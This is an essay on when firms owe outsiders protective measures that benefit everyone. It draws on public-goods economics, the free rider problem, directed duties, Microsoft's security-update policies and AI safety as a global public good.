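# When firms owe others protective measures that benefit everyone

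## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A protective measure is anything a firm can make, publish or do that lowers the risk of serious harm to people. Some of these measures help people who have paid nothing towards them. For example, a carmaker may leave a safety design unpatented, a software company may publish a fix for a security flaw, and an AI developer may share its method for testing models. Economists have a well-developed account of why markets supply too few such measures. There is much less agreement about whether a firm has a moral duty to supply one anyway, at its own expense.

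Suppose a firm sells control software to chemical plants. For $12m, it could build a tool that detects failing valves of any make before they leak, and it could post the tool online for any plant to use. The people who live around the plants are outsiders to the firm, meaning that its acts and omissions affect them but they are not its customers, workers, owners or contractual partners. The tool would reduce their expected loss by $40m, where expected loss is the sum of the harm from each possible leak multiplied by that leak's probability. The goodwill would also bring the firm $3m of extra revenue, all of it taken from rivals.

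Society as a whole would gain $28m from the tool ($40m minus $12m). The firm's $3m gain doesn't add to this total because its rivals would lose the same amount. The firm itself would lose $9m ($3m minus $12m), so it won't build the tool if it considers only its own profit.

### What kind of good the tool is

Two features of the protection explain why the firm can't collect more than $3m for something worth $40m. The economist Paul Samuelson described the first, now called non-rivalry, in 1954: when one person enjoys the good, nobody else has any less of it. One household's safety from a leak doesn't make the household next door less safe. Richard Musgrave contributed the second feature of the definition, non-excludability, which means that the supplier can't, at a reasonable cost, keep particular people from having the good. Once the valve holds, nobody can limit the protection to the households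 that paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* follows the usual definition, on which a public good has both features.

Musgrave and Samuelson disagreed for years about which feature mattered more. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds Musgrave's argument from exclusion in a footnote of 1941 and the two-part definition only in a paper of 1969. In the meantime, Samuelson objected that exclusion is often a mistake even where it is possible. A toll collector can keep drivers who don't pay off an uncrowded road, but each driver who turns back loses a trip that would have inconvenienced nobody. Musgrave eventually agreed. The same objection applies to the tool. The firm could sell licences, but each plant that declined to buy one would leave its neighbours exposed, even though another copy would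 cost the firm almost nothing.

Crossing the two features gives four kinds of good.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier can exclude people** | Private good: food, a gas mask | Club good: a film in a cinema, a leak-warning service for subscribers |
| **Supplier cannot exclude people** | Common-pool good: fish stocks, antidote in an unlocked public cabinet | Public good: national defence, the valve tool's protection of the neighbourhood |

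A good can move from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good until technology let broadcasters exclude people who hadn't paid. Some protective measures don't fit neatly into one category because they benefit only people who meet a condition.

The neighbours' safety is also an externality, an effect of a transaction on someone who is not party to it. Pollution is the textbook example of a bad externality, and a good one is the pollination of a nearby orchard by a beekeeper's bees. Every public good produces good externalities, but some things that produce them, such as the bees, are not public goods. There may be ways to keep the bees out of a given orchard, and a bee in one orchard is not in another.

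### Why the neighbours don't pay for it

If the tool is worth $40m to the people around the plants, they could presumably make up the firm's $9m shortfall themselves. If there were 40,000 households, each with $1,000 of expected loss at stake, a contribution of $225 from each would cover the shortfall and leave each household $775 better off.

Each of the 40,000 households does better to keep its $225, whatever the others do. If the others pay, it gets its $1,000 of protection whether or not it pays too. If they don't, its $225 buys nothing. This is the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods gives a version with two people, who each value a good at 100, where the good costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one of them buys it alone, she loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither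 pays and both end up with zero, though both would prefer the split.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours can't reach such an agreement, since each "would lay the whole burden on others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some people pay for a good and others enjoy it for nothing from cases where nobody makes the good at all. The valve tool is a case of the second kind. The households face a free rider problem, but none of them has taken advantage of anyone yet, and anyone who complains of unfairness will have to account for that.

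The theory also predicts more selfishness than people show. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and decide in secret how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €20, but a lone hold-out leaves with €28. Each student therefore earns the most by putting in nothing, yet total contributions are typically between 40% and 60% of the best possible amount. Contributions fall as the game is repeated and rise when the players can talk face to face. It would be rash to apply these percentages to boards of directors. But the prediction that the firm won't build the tool assumes that firms respond only to profit, which could be false of a particular firm. If firms could respond to nothing else, there would be little point in asking what they owe.

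### Good, required, owed

Arguments about cases like this one tend to slide between three claims:

- It would be good if the firm built the tool.
- The firm ought to build it.
- The firm owes it to the households to build it.

The $28m supports the claim that building the tool would be good, but is not enough by itself to establish it. Building the tool leaves the firm $9m worse off and its rivals $3m worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. It passes only the weaker test of the economists John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, which requires that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but not that they actually do so.

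Saying that the firm *ought* to build the tool means that it acts wrongly if it doesn't, at least if it has no sufficient excuse. This is different from saying that building the tool would be good, as a real case helps to show. In the late 1970s, the drug company Merck realised that a version of a drug it was developing for livestock might treat river blindness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, development would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the patients were too poor to pay. Merck went ahead, and in 2021 it was still giving the drug away. Hardly anyone doubts that this was good, but it is much harder to say whether Merck would have done wrong by shelving the compound. Even if it would have, it is a further question whether it would have wronged the patients.

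That last question is about what philosophers call a directed duty. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, starts with someone who promises to help Stephanie move house. He ought to help, and he also owes it *to Stephanie* to help, so he wrongs her in particular if he stays at home. Not all duties are directed. It may be wrong to cut down a redwood for fun even if the logger wrongs no person by doing it. de Kenessey (2019) suggests that duties to give to charity and to recycle may also be undirected.

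Jonker argues that the direction of a duty makes a practical difference after a breach. The person to whom the duty was owed is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and she is the one who can forgive. He rejects the view that only she may demand performance, because when a victim is too timid to speak up, it is good if somebody else insists on her behalf. Suppose a valve fails and the tool would have caught it. If the firm merely ought to have built the tool, the injured households can criticise it, but so can anyone who reads about the leak. If the firm owed them the tool, it must also apologise and make amends to them.

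Outsiders have had no dealings with the firm, but this does not by itself rule out a directed duty to them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert comes close to saying that it does, because on her account the standing to demand something as one's own comes from a joint commitment, and strangers have none. Jonker replies that this revises the ordinary idea of owing, since a man who burns down a stranger's house surely wrongs the stranger. The reply works, but it does not cover the households' complaint, which would be that the firm failed to help, not that it did harm. That complaint at least makes sense, since the philosopher Michael Thompson includes wronging someone by *not* doing something among the basic forms such judgements take. Whether a judgement of that form is true of the valve tool needs a separate argument.

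In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Jonker gave one such argument for a related case. He said that when a company's recklessness endangers people near its operations, their interests can give the company duties to them even though they are not customers. This argument would apply to the valve tool if the firm's own software made the valves fail, but it doesn't obviously apply to valves that other companies made badly.

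Duties also differ in how much choice they leave the agent. A narrow duty fixes what the agent must do on a given occasion. If the firm's engineers see a valve about to burst this afternoon, a duty to warn the plant leaves them no choice about what to do. A wide duty lets the agent decide whom to help, when and how much. A firm with a wide duty to help protect people from serious harm might build the valve tool or spend the $12m on a burns unit, and the households near the plants could not complain if it chose the burns unit. Many confident claims about what firms owe go wrong here, because it is fairly easy to argue that a prosperous firm should do something for people at risk, but quite hard to get from there to a duty to build this tool this year.

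Narrow duties are often directed, but the two properties are distinct. The duty to spare the redwood is narrow but not owed to any particular person. If a father owes it to his daughter to spend time with her but can choose which evenings, his duty is directed and wide.

Finally, other reasons can outweigh a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on business ethics gives the example of a whistleblower, who may have a duty of loyalty to her firm even though preventing a great enough harm to society may matter more. But Jonker, following Joseph Raz, points out that a duty typically excludes certain considerations. If an old friend turns up in town on the day of Stephanie's move, a person who takes his promise seriously doesn't weigh the pleasure of the friend's company at all. So if the firm does have a duty to build the tool, the duty may exclude making less money as a reason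 not to build it, but it probably doesn't exclude going bankrupt. Whether a $9m loss is more like making less money or going bankrupt depends on the firm.

### What it means for a firm to have a duty

So far, "the firm" has been shorthand for whoever must act, and some philosophers think it can only be shorthand. Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation cannot bear responsibility for its actions, because its members bring those actions about. Peter French held that firms have their own decision-making structures, through which they act intentionally. Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a group's decisions can differ from those of its members. For example, three directors might vote on whether to build the valve tool. Ana thinks it will work and that the firm can afford it. Ben thinks it will work but costs too much. Carla thinks it is affordable but won't work. Only Ana would build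 it. But two of the three think it will work, and two think the firm can afford it. If the board votes on each question separately and acts on the results, the firm will build a tool that most of its directors would have rejected.

This dispute matters less for judging a case than one might expect. Saying that the firm has the duty means that the firm's money, staff and knowledge should go into meeting it. Its managers must then see to this as part of their job, but they don't have to pay $9m from their own savings. The owners get a lower return, which is why Milton Friedman objected to managers spending on social causes at all. Even someone who doubts that firms have duties can ask the question. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that if only individuals have duties to help, the best way for many of them to do so may still be through the firms they work in.

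### Why not leave it to the state?

Economists have usually concluded instead that government should solve the free rider problem. Adam Smith thought the sovereign should maintain public works that would never repay a private builder. John Stuart Mill thought nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest without a compulsory levy, because passing ships can't be made to pay a toll. The state can tax the 40,000 households $225 each and give the firm its $9m.

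Where a competent state is ready to do this, it may well be the best answer, and the firm's duty may be only to tell the regulator what the tool could do and build it at a fair price. But even if the state should supply something, that doesn't settle what a firm should do while the state isn't supplying it. Sometimes the state is too weak or too corrupt. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 garment workers, the multinational companies that bought from the country's factories, not the government, put new building codes and a system of enforcement in place. Sometimes the people at risk live in many countries, and no one government can tax them all. And sometimes only the firm's engineers know that a tool is possible, so the state can't commission it.

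### The order of judgement

Taking the questions in order works best when judging a particular case, because the early answers change what the later questions are about. For example, if the firm's own software causes the leaks, the argument is mainly about the harm the firm does and has little to do with charity.

1. What kind of good is the measure, and can the firm keep people from its benefit?
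2. Whose risk does it reduce: one that the firm creates, or one that comes from elsewhere?
3. Which grounds for a duty apply, such as preventing serious harm or doing a fair share?
4. What does the firm's role in the market permit it to do, and with whose money?
5. How should the burden fall on this firm and on the others who could act?
6. In what form should the firm provide the measure: open to all, at a price, or to a restricted group?

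## Is the benefit conditional or unconditional?

An *unconditional good* benefits people whether or not they have contributed. The valve tool is one, because it would protect the neighbours even if they didn't pay for it. Many other protective measures are *conditional goods*, which benefit a person only if that person meets a condition, usually paying or contributing. The difference affects what an outsider could complain about. If a measure already protects her for free, she can't complain that the firm is keeping it from her. She might be able to complain if the firm has the measure and she goes without it because she didn't pay.

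"Conditional" and "unconditional" are working terms here for sorting cases by who gets the benefit. They are unrelated to Kant's contrast between conditional and unconditional goodness, which concerns what makes something valuable. Kant held that only a good will is good without qualification, and that things like courage and wealth are good only when a good will directs them.

Conditionality also differs from excludability. A good is excludable if the supplier *could* withhold it, and conditional if people *actually* go without it unless they meet the terms. A software company that could charge for a security fix but posts it online for free has made an excludable good unconditional. A non-excludable good can't be conditional once it exists, because nobody can withhold it from people who don't meet the terms. But a supplier can still refuse to make such a good until someone pays.

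### Goods that nobody can refuse

Some unconditional goods are also *compulsory goods*, meaning that the people they reach can't avoid receiving them. National defence is an example, since a resident who thinks the army is too large gets as much defence as one who thinks it is too small. People seem able to opt out of some public goods, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats all of them as compulsory because they are non-excludable. When radio was a public good, for example, a household could leave the set off. The valve tool's protection is compulsory, since a family could escape it only by moving away, but a free security fix is not, since the owner of a computer can decline to install it.

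Compulsion matters because some people may not want the good. The philosopher David Schmidtz calls people who really do get nothing from a public good, or are worse off for it, "honest holdouts". *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods* (Bieber and de Jongh 2023) gives the example of people whose allergies flare up because of the trees in a city park. Honest holdouts are probably rarer where the good is protection from serious harm, since almost everyone wants to be protected from a chemical leak, for example. But a company that scanned everybody's messages for malicious links would protect some people who would rather have kept their privacy. Whether people who receive a compulsory good owe anything in return is a separate question about fairness.

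A good can be unconditional in the relevant sense even if people must meet some requirement to benefit from it. To benefit from a lighthouse, a person needs a boat and a reason to sail near that coast. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff's definition of a public good allows for this. Her open access condition permits entrance barriers, as long as they don't come with criteria that list the beneficiaries and exclude everyone else. Needing a boat is a barrier, but it doesn't come with such criteria. Kallhoff also replaces non-rivalry with "basic availability", which requires that there be some level of use at which everyone who benefits gets the same amount and kind of benefit. A lighthouse meets this condition even if a very crowded sea would spoil the benefit.

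Open access is a useful test of whether a firm's terms make a benefit conditional. A fix for an old version of Windows can be open to everyone even though it is no use to people who don't run that version. Access is restricted if only organisations with a support contract can download the fix. The test is harder to apply to a price that anyone may pay, because the firm doesn't specify in advance who can have the fix, but the price still shuts out people who can't afford it. When the question is what a firm owes, it makes sense to count the price as a condition, since the firm chose it and could drop it.

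### Production, access and effect

A condition can attach to a protective measure at three points, and the same measure can be conditional at one and unconditional at another.

*Production* is conditional if the measure will exist only if others pay. Suppose the valve firm announces that it will build the tool only if the 40,000 households pledge a total of $9m. The tool is then a threshold good, one that exists only if total contributions reach a certain level. If the pledges reach $9m, a household that pledged nothing is as safe as its neighbours. The firm could improve its chances with an assurance contract, under which each pledge binds only if enough other people pledge too. Households would then have no reason to fear paying for nothing, but they would still be tempted to let others pay.

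*Access* is conditional if only people who pay can get the measure itself. The firm could sell licences for the tool, and a plant without one couldn't run it.

*Effect* concerns people who don't have access. The families near a plant will never run the valve tool, but they benefit if the plant does. Since outsiders are by definition not the firm's customers, effect usually matters most to them, and people debating whether a measure is "free" or "paid" can overlook it.

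The history of lighthouses shows how the three can differ. John Stuart Mill was right that nobody could charge a passing ship for seeing the light. But a port can turn a ship away, and as the economist Ronald Coase showed in 1974, dues that shipowners paid in port often funded British lighthouses. The dues depended on a ship's tonnage and applied to every voyage into or out of a British port. So production of the light depended on payment, but access to it did not. A ship sailing from Norway to Spain without calling at a British port could see the light without paying.

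Firms can finance protective measures they can't charge for by tying them to a good they can charge for. But a competitor can sell that good without supplying the protective measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopping centre that offers free parking and pays for it through higher prices in its shops. A rival opens next door without a car park, lets its customers use the first centre's spaces, and undercuts its prices.

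Access to a paid security update is conditional on payment. Its production often is too, since a vendor has little reason to keep writing fixes for an old product when few people pay for them. How the update affects people who don't buy it depends on how the attack spreads.

One example of a published test method is an AI developer's procedure for checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The developer needs the procedure for its own models, so it would probably write one whether or not anyone else paid. Once the developer publishes it, anyone can read it, although running it takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The public benefits only if developers run the test and act on what they find, and members of the public can't meet that condition by paying or by doing anything else.

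| | Production: does it exist only if others pay? | Access: must people pay to get it? | Effect: do people without access gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lighthouse funded by port dues** | Yes | No | Yes: lifeboat crews have fewer wrecks to attend |
| **Paid security update** | Often | Yes | Yes, if the attack spreads between machines and enough people buy |
| **Published test method** | Usually not | No, but using it takes staff and computers | Only if developers run it and act on the results |

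### When a fix for some protects everyone

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Suppose each infected machine infects three others before its owner cleans it up. Ten infections lead to 30 more, then 90, then 270. Now a vendor starts selling a fix that makes a machine immune. If half of all machines have the fix and the worm picks its targets at random, half of its attempts fail. Each infected machine then infects only 1.5 others, but the outbreak still grows. If two thirds have the fix, each infected machine infects just one other and the outbreak stops growing, and with any more protection it shrinks. At 80%, ten infections lead to six more, then about four, and the worm dies out after infecting around 25 machines in total.

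If each infected machine would infect *R* others when no machine has protection, the share of machines that must have the fix is 1 − 1/*R*, or two thirds when *R* = 3.

If the vendor sells the fix to the owners of 80% of a million machines, the owners of the other 200,000 pay nothing and still face almost no risk, because the fix protects them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that the fewer people have a contagious disease, the less likely any healthy person is to catch it, and that nobody can exclude her from that benefit.

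Self-interested buyers won't buy quite enough copies of the fix to stop the worm. As more people buy it, the risk to everyone else falls, and so does their reason to buy. In the standard mathematical model of an epidemic, an unprotected machine's chance of catching this worm is 94% if no machines have the fix, 58% if half do, 31% at 60%, and 9% at 65%. Suppose an infection costs its victim $300 and the fix costs $30. The fix is then worth buying only while the chance of infection is above 10%, so sales stop when just under 65% of machines have it. The worm will still infect about 35,000 of the million machines, at a cost of $10.5m. About 18,000 more copies, costing only about $540,000 at full price, would take coverage to two thirds and prevent nearly all of these infections, but nobody who considers only their own risk will buy them.

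These results depend on several assumptions, and a person judging a real case should check them:

- A worm may spread faster. If each infected machine infects 20 others, 95% of machines need the fix.
- The fix may be imperfect. If it works on only 80% of the machines that install it, about 83% must install it to stop a worm with *R* = 3.
- Unprotected machines may be close together. A hospital where every computer runs the same old system can have an outbreak of its own, however well protected the rest of the country is.
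- The harm may not spread at all. If criminals choose each victim individually, a fix that one company buys does nothing for its neighbours. It could even make them worse off, as a burglar alarm does if the burglar simply tries the house next door.

### Why the line moves

How easily a supplier can exclude people depends partly on the good itself, but also on technology and law. Cars are private goods because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes thieves. If a government banned car locks or stopped prosecuting theft, cars would become non-excludable. Software suppliers similarly rely on licence checks and copyright to exclude people.

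A supplier's own choices can also affect whether people can be excluded from a benefit. The economist Tyler Cowen credits Boudewijn Bouckaert with suggesting that some goods are public only because the government provides them. When the state gives something away, nobody has a reason to develop ways of excluding people from it. Likewise, a company that has always given away its security fixes may have had no reason to develop ways of limiting who gets them. So when a firm says that it can't charge for a measure, or that it can't afford to let everyone have it, its own choices may be the reason.

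A good can also be public for some people and not for others. In Mancur Olson's example, nobody can stop people who live in tall buildings along a parade route from watching the parade, but people who want a seat in the stands must buy a ticket. A licensed valve tool would be similar. Plants would have to buy a license to use it, while families living nearby would benefit without paying.

Finally, ideas are harder to withhold than the products based on them. A steam engine is a private good, although the idea behind it is a public one. A patent lets the inventor exclude people from using an idea for a time, even though anyone can read about it. In an AI test method, the idea is the written procedure. A developer that publishes it can't take it back, but can still charge other companies to run the test for them. "The firm should share its test" could therefore mean that the firm should publish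 the procedure or that it should run the test for others, which is much more expensive.

### Can need draw the line instead?

Protective measures may not divide neatly into essential ones, which a firm should supply unconditionally, and optional ones, on which it may set terms. Political philosophers have drawn a similar distinction for taxes. They say the state may force even honest holdouts to pay for essential public goods, which are the ones justice requires, such as law and order. Discretionary public goods, such as fireworks, need some further justification. Bieber and de Jongh argue that no one can sort public goods into these two lists.

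They first point out that what people need depends on the society they live in. Hardly anyone needed internet access to take part in society in the early 1990s, but by the early 2020s most people arguably did. A good can also become essential because of existing injustice. If everyone can afford health care, justice may not require the state to provide it, but that changes if growing inequality prices some people out.

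Bieber and de Jongh next argue that the two lists can't be saved by drawing up new ones for each society, because whether one good is essential depends on which others are available. Everyone needs drinking water, but a public water company may not be essential to providing it. If the state offered free courses in digging wells and free checks of water quality, people might be able to supply themselves. Neither the company nor the courses would then be essential. Justice would require only that some combination of goods meet the need.

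Even with everything else fixed, we still have to decide how much of a good to supply, and in what form. National defence is the textbook example of an essential good. NATO has a norm of spending 2% of GDP on it, but it would be odd to say that justice requires every euro up to 2% and none beyond. A military parade seems discretionary, but the soldiers in it are also training. And no country can afford to eliminate all risk of running out of ammunition or medicine, so at some point extra reserves stop being essential, though it's hard to say where.

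One reply is that essential goods are benefits, not the means of providing them. Sailors need to know where they are, and a lighthouse is only one way to find out. Bieber and de Jongh answer that someone still has to choose between lighthouses, foghorns and satellite navigation, and that whichever is chosen will probably also serve some less pressing purposes. It also remains unclear how much of the benefit people are entitled to, and how reliably it must be provided.

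Bieber and de Jongh write about what states may force people to pay for, but most of their argument carries over to firms. Whether the valve tool is essential depends on whether safety inspectors would find the failing valves anyway. With security updates, the problem is how long they should continue. A fix in the first year after release and a fix in the fifteenth may protect against equally bad attacks, but it is harder to argue that the firm must supply the second. Bieber and de Jongh think the distinction between essential and discretionary applies to the uses of a good, so one good can be partly each. Their argument doesn't show that the distinction is useless, and they don't claim it does. But a critic of a firm can't point to the word "safety" and conclude that the firm must supply the measure to everyone for free. She has to say what people need protection from and what else already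 protects them.

### Two sets of Windows updates

Microsoft has changed the conditions on its security fixes several times, and its decisions show how much depends on the supplier's choice.

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCrypt, better known as WannaCry, spread to computers around the world and locked their owners' files. Microsoft had issued a fix in March for the versions of Windows that it still supported, which did not include Windows XP. Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks* (2017) dates the end of support for most XP computers to 2014. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) describes XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 as "in custom support only", a separate arrangement that organisations ordinarily paid for. In response to the attack, Microsoft took what it called a "highly unusual step" and let anyone download the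 fix for these older systems.

Microsoft had made access to the fix conditional, then made it unconditional almost overnight. This was easy because an extra copy of a fix costs next to nothing. Its stated reason was "the principle of protecting our customer ecosystem overall", which is at least partly about effect, since a worm has fewer places to spread when more machines have the fix. The principle refers to customers, but the worm also put outsiders at risk, such as the patients of England's National Health Service, which was among the victims.

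Unconditional access wasn't enough to protect everyone. Organisations running supported versions of Windows could install the fix from March, but in May Microsoft was still urging some of them to do it. A month later, Microsoft (2017) gave all its customers, again including those on older versions, another set of fixes, this time because of an elevated risk of attacks by governments and copycats.

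Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 and now provides critical and important fixes only to people who enrol in its Extended Security Updates programme. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* lists three ways for home users to enrol, all of which require a Microsoft account: syncing their PC settings with the account, redeeming 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points, or paying $30. One licence covers up to ten devices.

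Terms are different in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The consumer group Euroconsumers argued that Microsoft was breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act by linking security updates to its other services. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Accepts to Make Windows 10 Extended Security Updates Free for EU*, Microsoft then agreed to a free option there that didn't require backing up settings or using reward points. Consumer Reports had made a similar complaint in the United States, where the conditions remain, which suggests that European law made a difference.

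| Who wants the updates | What Microsoft asks for |
|---|---|
| Home users outside the EEA | Syncing PC settings, 1,000 reward points or $30 |
| Home users in the EEA | Staying signed in with a Microsoft account, or a one-time payment |
| Organisations | Microsoft set a price of $61 per device for the first year, doubling each year for up to three years |
| Users of Windows 10 virtual machines on Azure and certain other services | Nothing extra |

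An office with ten computers would pay $610 for the first year and $4,270 over three years, while a household with ten computers could pay $30 or nothing. The differences come from what Microsoft can charge, what it wants people to use and what the law allows, and have little to do with the cost of writing or copying a fix.

The table also shows that a condition needn't involve money. Syncing settings is free, but it ties the user more closely to Microsoft's services. Almost anyone with a suitable computer can meet that condition, so it excludes far fewer people than a high price would. It still excludes people who object to having a Microsoft account or never find out that they need to enrol.

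That could matter to outsiders because so many of these machines are in use. Sims, in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*, cites figures from Dell's earnings call suggesting that around a billion PCs still ran Windows 10 at the end of 2025. Hundreds of millions of them can't run Windows 11. If a worm like WannaCry exploited a new flaw, everyone's risk would depend partly on what share of these machines were enrolled. In June 2026, Microsoft extended the consumer programme by a year, to 12 October 2027. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year of free security* (2026) reports that it did so by updating its documentation and an old blog post, without a formal announcement. This is strange, because the protection works better when more people enrol.

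### Is AI safety a global public good?

A global public good is one whose benefits are worldwide, such as a stable climate. Several groups have applied the term to AI safety, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether it fits. One difficulty is that the groups mean different things. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, meant safety protocols and verification methods. The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration in September 2024 meant scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report from July 2024 emphasised the ability to govern AI.

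The argument in favour starts with incentives, because developers, like the valve firm, will tend to invest too little in safety. Safety knowledge is also non-rival and tends to spread. A company can keep a new technique secret for a while, but AI researchers have traditionally published their papers and code, and Blomquist and colleagues expect most advances to influence the whole field eventually. If that is right, there is a case for public funding and for coordination between countries.

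Contributions to safety can combine in different ways. Sometimes the total effort counts, as with common standards that many developers have to help write. Sometimes one success is enough. If a single laboratory found a practical way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, everyone could use it. Sometimes the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is, as when one country's failure to monitor a disease exposes the rest. How much a firm achieves by giving a measure away depends on which of these cases applies. For example, a published test method won't do much good if the developer that most needs it ignores it.

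However, much of what produces safety is excludable or rivalrous. Computing power and expert staff are both, and governments may want to keep safety tools from their competitors. Blomquist and colleagues reply that safety could be a public good even if the tools are not. That seems right, because nobody could exclude a particular person from a world with a low risk of AI disasters. That benefit would be unconditional and, for practical purposes, compulsory. But it doesn't follow that the benefit of any particular test or technique is unconditional, or that its owner must make it so.

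A more serious problem is that safety research can make AI systems more capable. A better understanding of how a model works may help people supervise it, but it may also help them build a more powerful and dangerous one. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms among the measures that are easier to separate from capabilities, but they list evaluation methods that require sophisticated AI reasoning among those that are harder to separate. Test methods therefore vary too much to support a general claim that publishing one is safe. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as advances in safety.

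The label might also reduce private investment, because companies that expect to be made to share their results have less reason to pay for them. The size of this effect depends on why a company does the work. A developer that needs a test for its own models will probably write it anyway, but a start-up that hopes to make its living by selling tests may not.

Safety requirements could also affect poorer countries, because they could slow the use of advanced AI everywhere, even though only a handful of countries develop it. Developing countries raised a similar objection in climate negotiations, fearing that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. This led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have a stake in the problem but not the same obligations.

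Blomquist and colleagues' concern most relevant to what firms owe is that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken accountability. People now tend to hold leading developers and powerful states responsible for AI safety, and the label could spread that responsibility across so many parties that none feels much of it. This is an objection to using the label, but it doesn't show that the label is false. A river free of chemicals is a public good for the town beside it, but a factory that discharges into the river still has a special responsibility to keep it clean.

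## Does the measure reduce the firm's own risk or someone else's?

A factory has a special responsibility for what it discharges into a river because, as most people see it, harming someone is harder to justify than not helping them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject this distinction, and almost all their opponents accept it.

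If the opponents are right, a firm must accept higher costs to avoid injuring people than to protect them from injuries it plays no part in causing. It also has less choice, because it can't make up for injuring the people next door by paying for a burns unit in another city. So it makes sense to work out who creates the risk that a measure reduces before appealing to a duty of beneficence, which is a duty to help others or prevent harm to them.

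### An example with 1,000 injuries

Suppose one type of machine injures 1,000 people a year. One firm's machines cause 300 of the injuries, and other companies' machines cause 700. For $5m a year, the firm could make a fix that prevents 150 of its 300. For $20m a year, it could take a broader measure that prevents those 150 and 350 of the injuries from other companies' machines.

The broader measure costs $20m and prevents 500 injuries, at $40,000 each. It's better to divide that cost according to who would have caused the injuries. The first $5m keeps the firm from injuring 150 people, at about $33,000 each, and the firm owes it as harm avoidance. The remaining $15m prevents 350 injuries that other companies would have caused, at about $43,000 each. The firm may owe this too, but only on some other ground, such as a duty to prevent serious harm or to do its fair share.

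This division does not depend on value for money. If the remaining $15m prevented all 700 of the other companies' injuries, it would cost only about $21,000 per injury and do more good per dollar than the first $5m, but a duty to spend it would still need a justification other than reducing the firm's own risk.

A lack of money is also a weaker excuse when the firm itself causes the harm. It may be a good excuse for not helping strangers, but a firm that can't afford to stop its machines from injuring people can still take those machines off the market.

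### Restraint and contribution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways people can produce a public good. In constraint cases, they limit their own harmful behaviour, for example by polluting less. In resource contribution cases, they give up something of their own, as when they volunteer to defend their country.

A firm can provide the same public benefit by reducing its own risk or someone else's. A software company can make the internet safer by removing flaws from its own program or by publishing a tool that finds flaws in anybody's. A smelter can clean up a town's air by filtering its own chimney or by paying for a filter on the power station across the road. Even if both filters remove the same amount of smoke, and so bring the same total benefit, a family in the town can object to what the smelter's smoke is doing to them, but can only ask the smelter for help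 with the power station's.

A polluter can't answer this family by pointing out that nobody else has cut back. When everyone uses a shared resource without limit, it is hard to see how one user could accuse another of unfairness, since they all did the same. But the people they deprived of it can still complain, as a later generation could if earlier ones had used it all up. Likewise, the family has a complaint against both the smelter and the power station, even if those two have none against each other.

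### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

The philosopher James Rachels doubted that harming is worse in itself than failing to help. He imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

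Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how bad unjustified acts are. Police need less justification than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Similarly, a firm that lets people die out of spite may be as bad as one that kills them, even though firms generally need weaker reasons for not helping than for harming.

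Philippa Foot tried to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm by listing four ways a person can be related to a sequence of events that ends in harm. In a gas leak, one company might start the sequence by releasing the gas, and another might sustain it by keeping a pump running that would otherwise have stopped. A third might enable the harm by taking down a wall that would have held the gas back, and a fourth might fail to prevent it by not closing the valve when it sees the leak. Foot counted starting and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and failing to prevent as allowing it.

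Quinn argues that doing harm should be harder to justify because, if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't single out rights against harm, since nothing Quinn says rules out giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body instead. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if we are protected both from other people's harmful effects on them and from demands that we use them for other people's benefit. This would explain both the strict duty not to harm and the freedom not to help.

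Woollard's argument probably supports the strict duty better than the freedom when the agent is a firm. The strict duty protects the victim, who has a body whether a person or a firm injures her, while the freedom protects the agent, and a firm has no body, only property that it holds for its owners. Frances Kamm makes a similar point about self-driving cars, that reasons against harming arguably apply to machines when they rest on the victim's status but may not when they rest on the agent's personal point of view.

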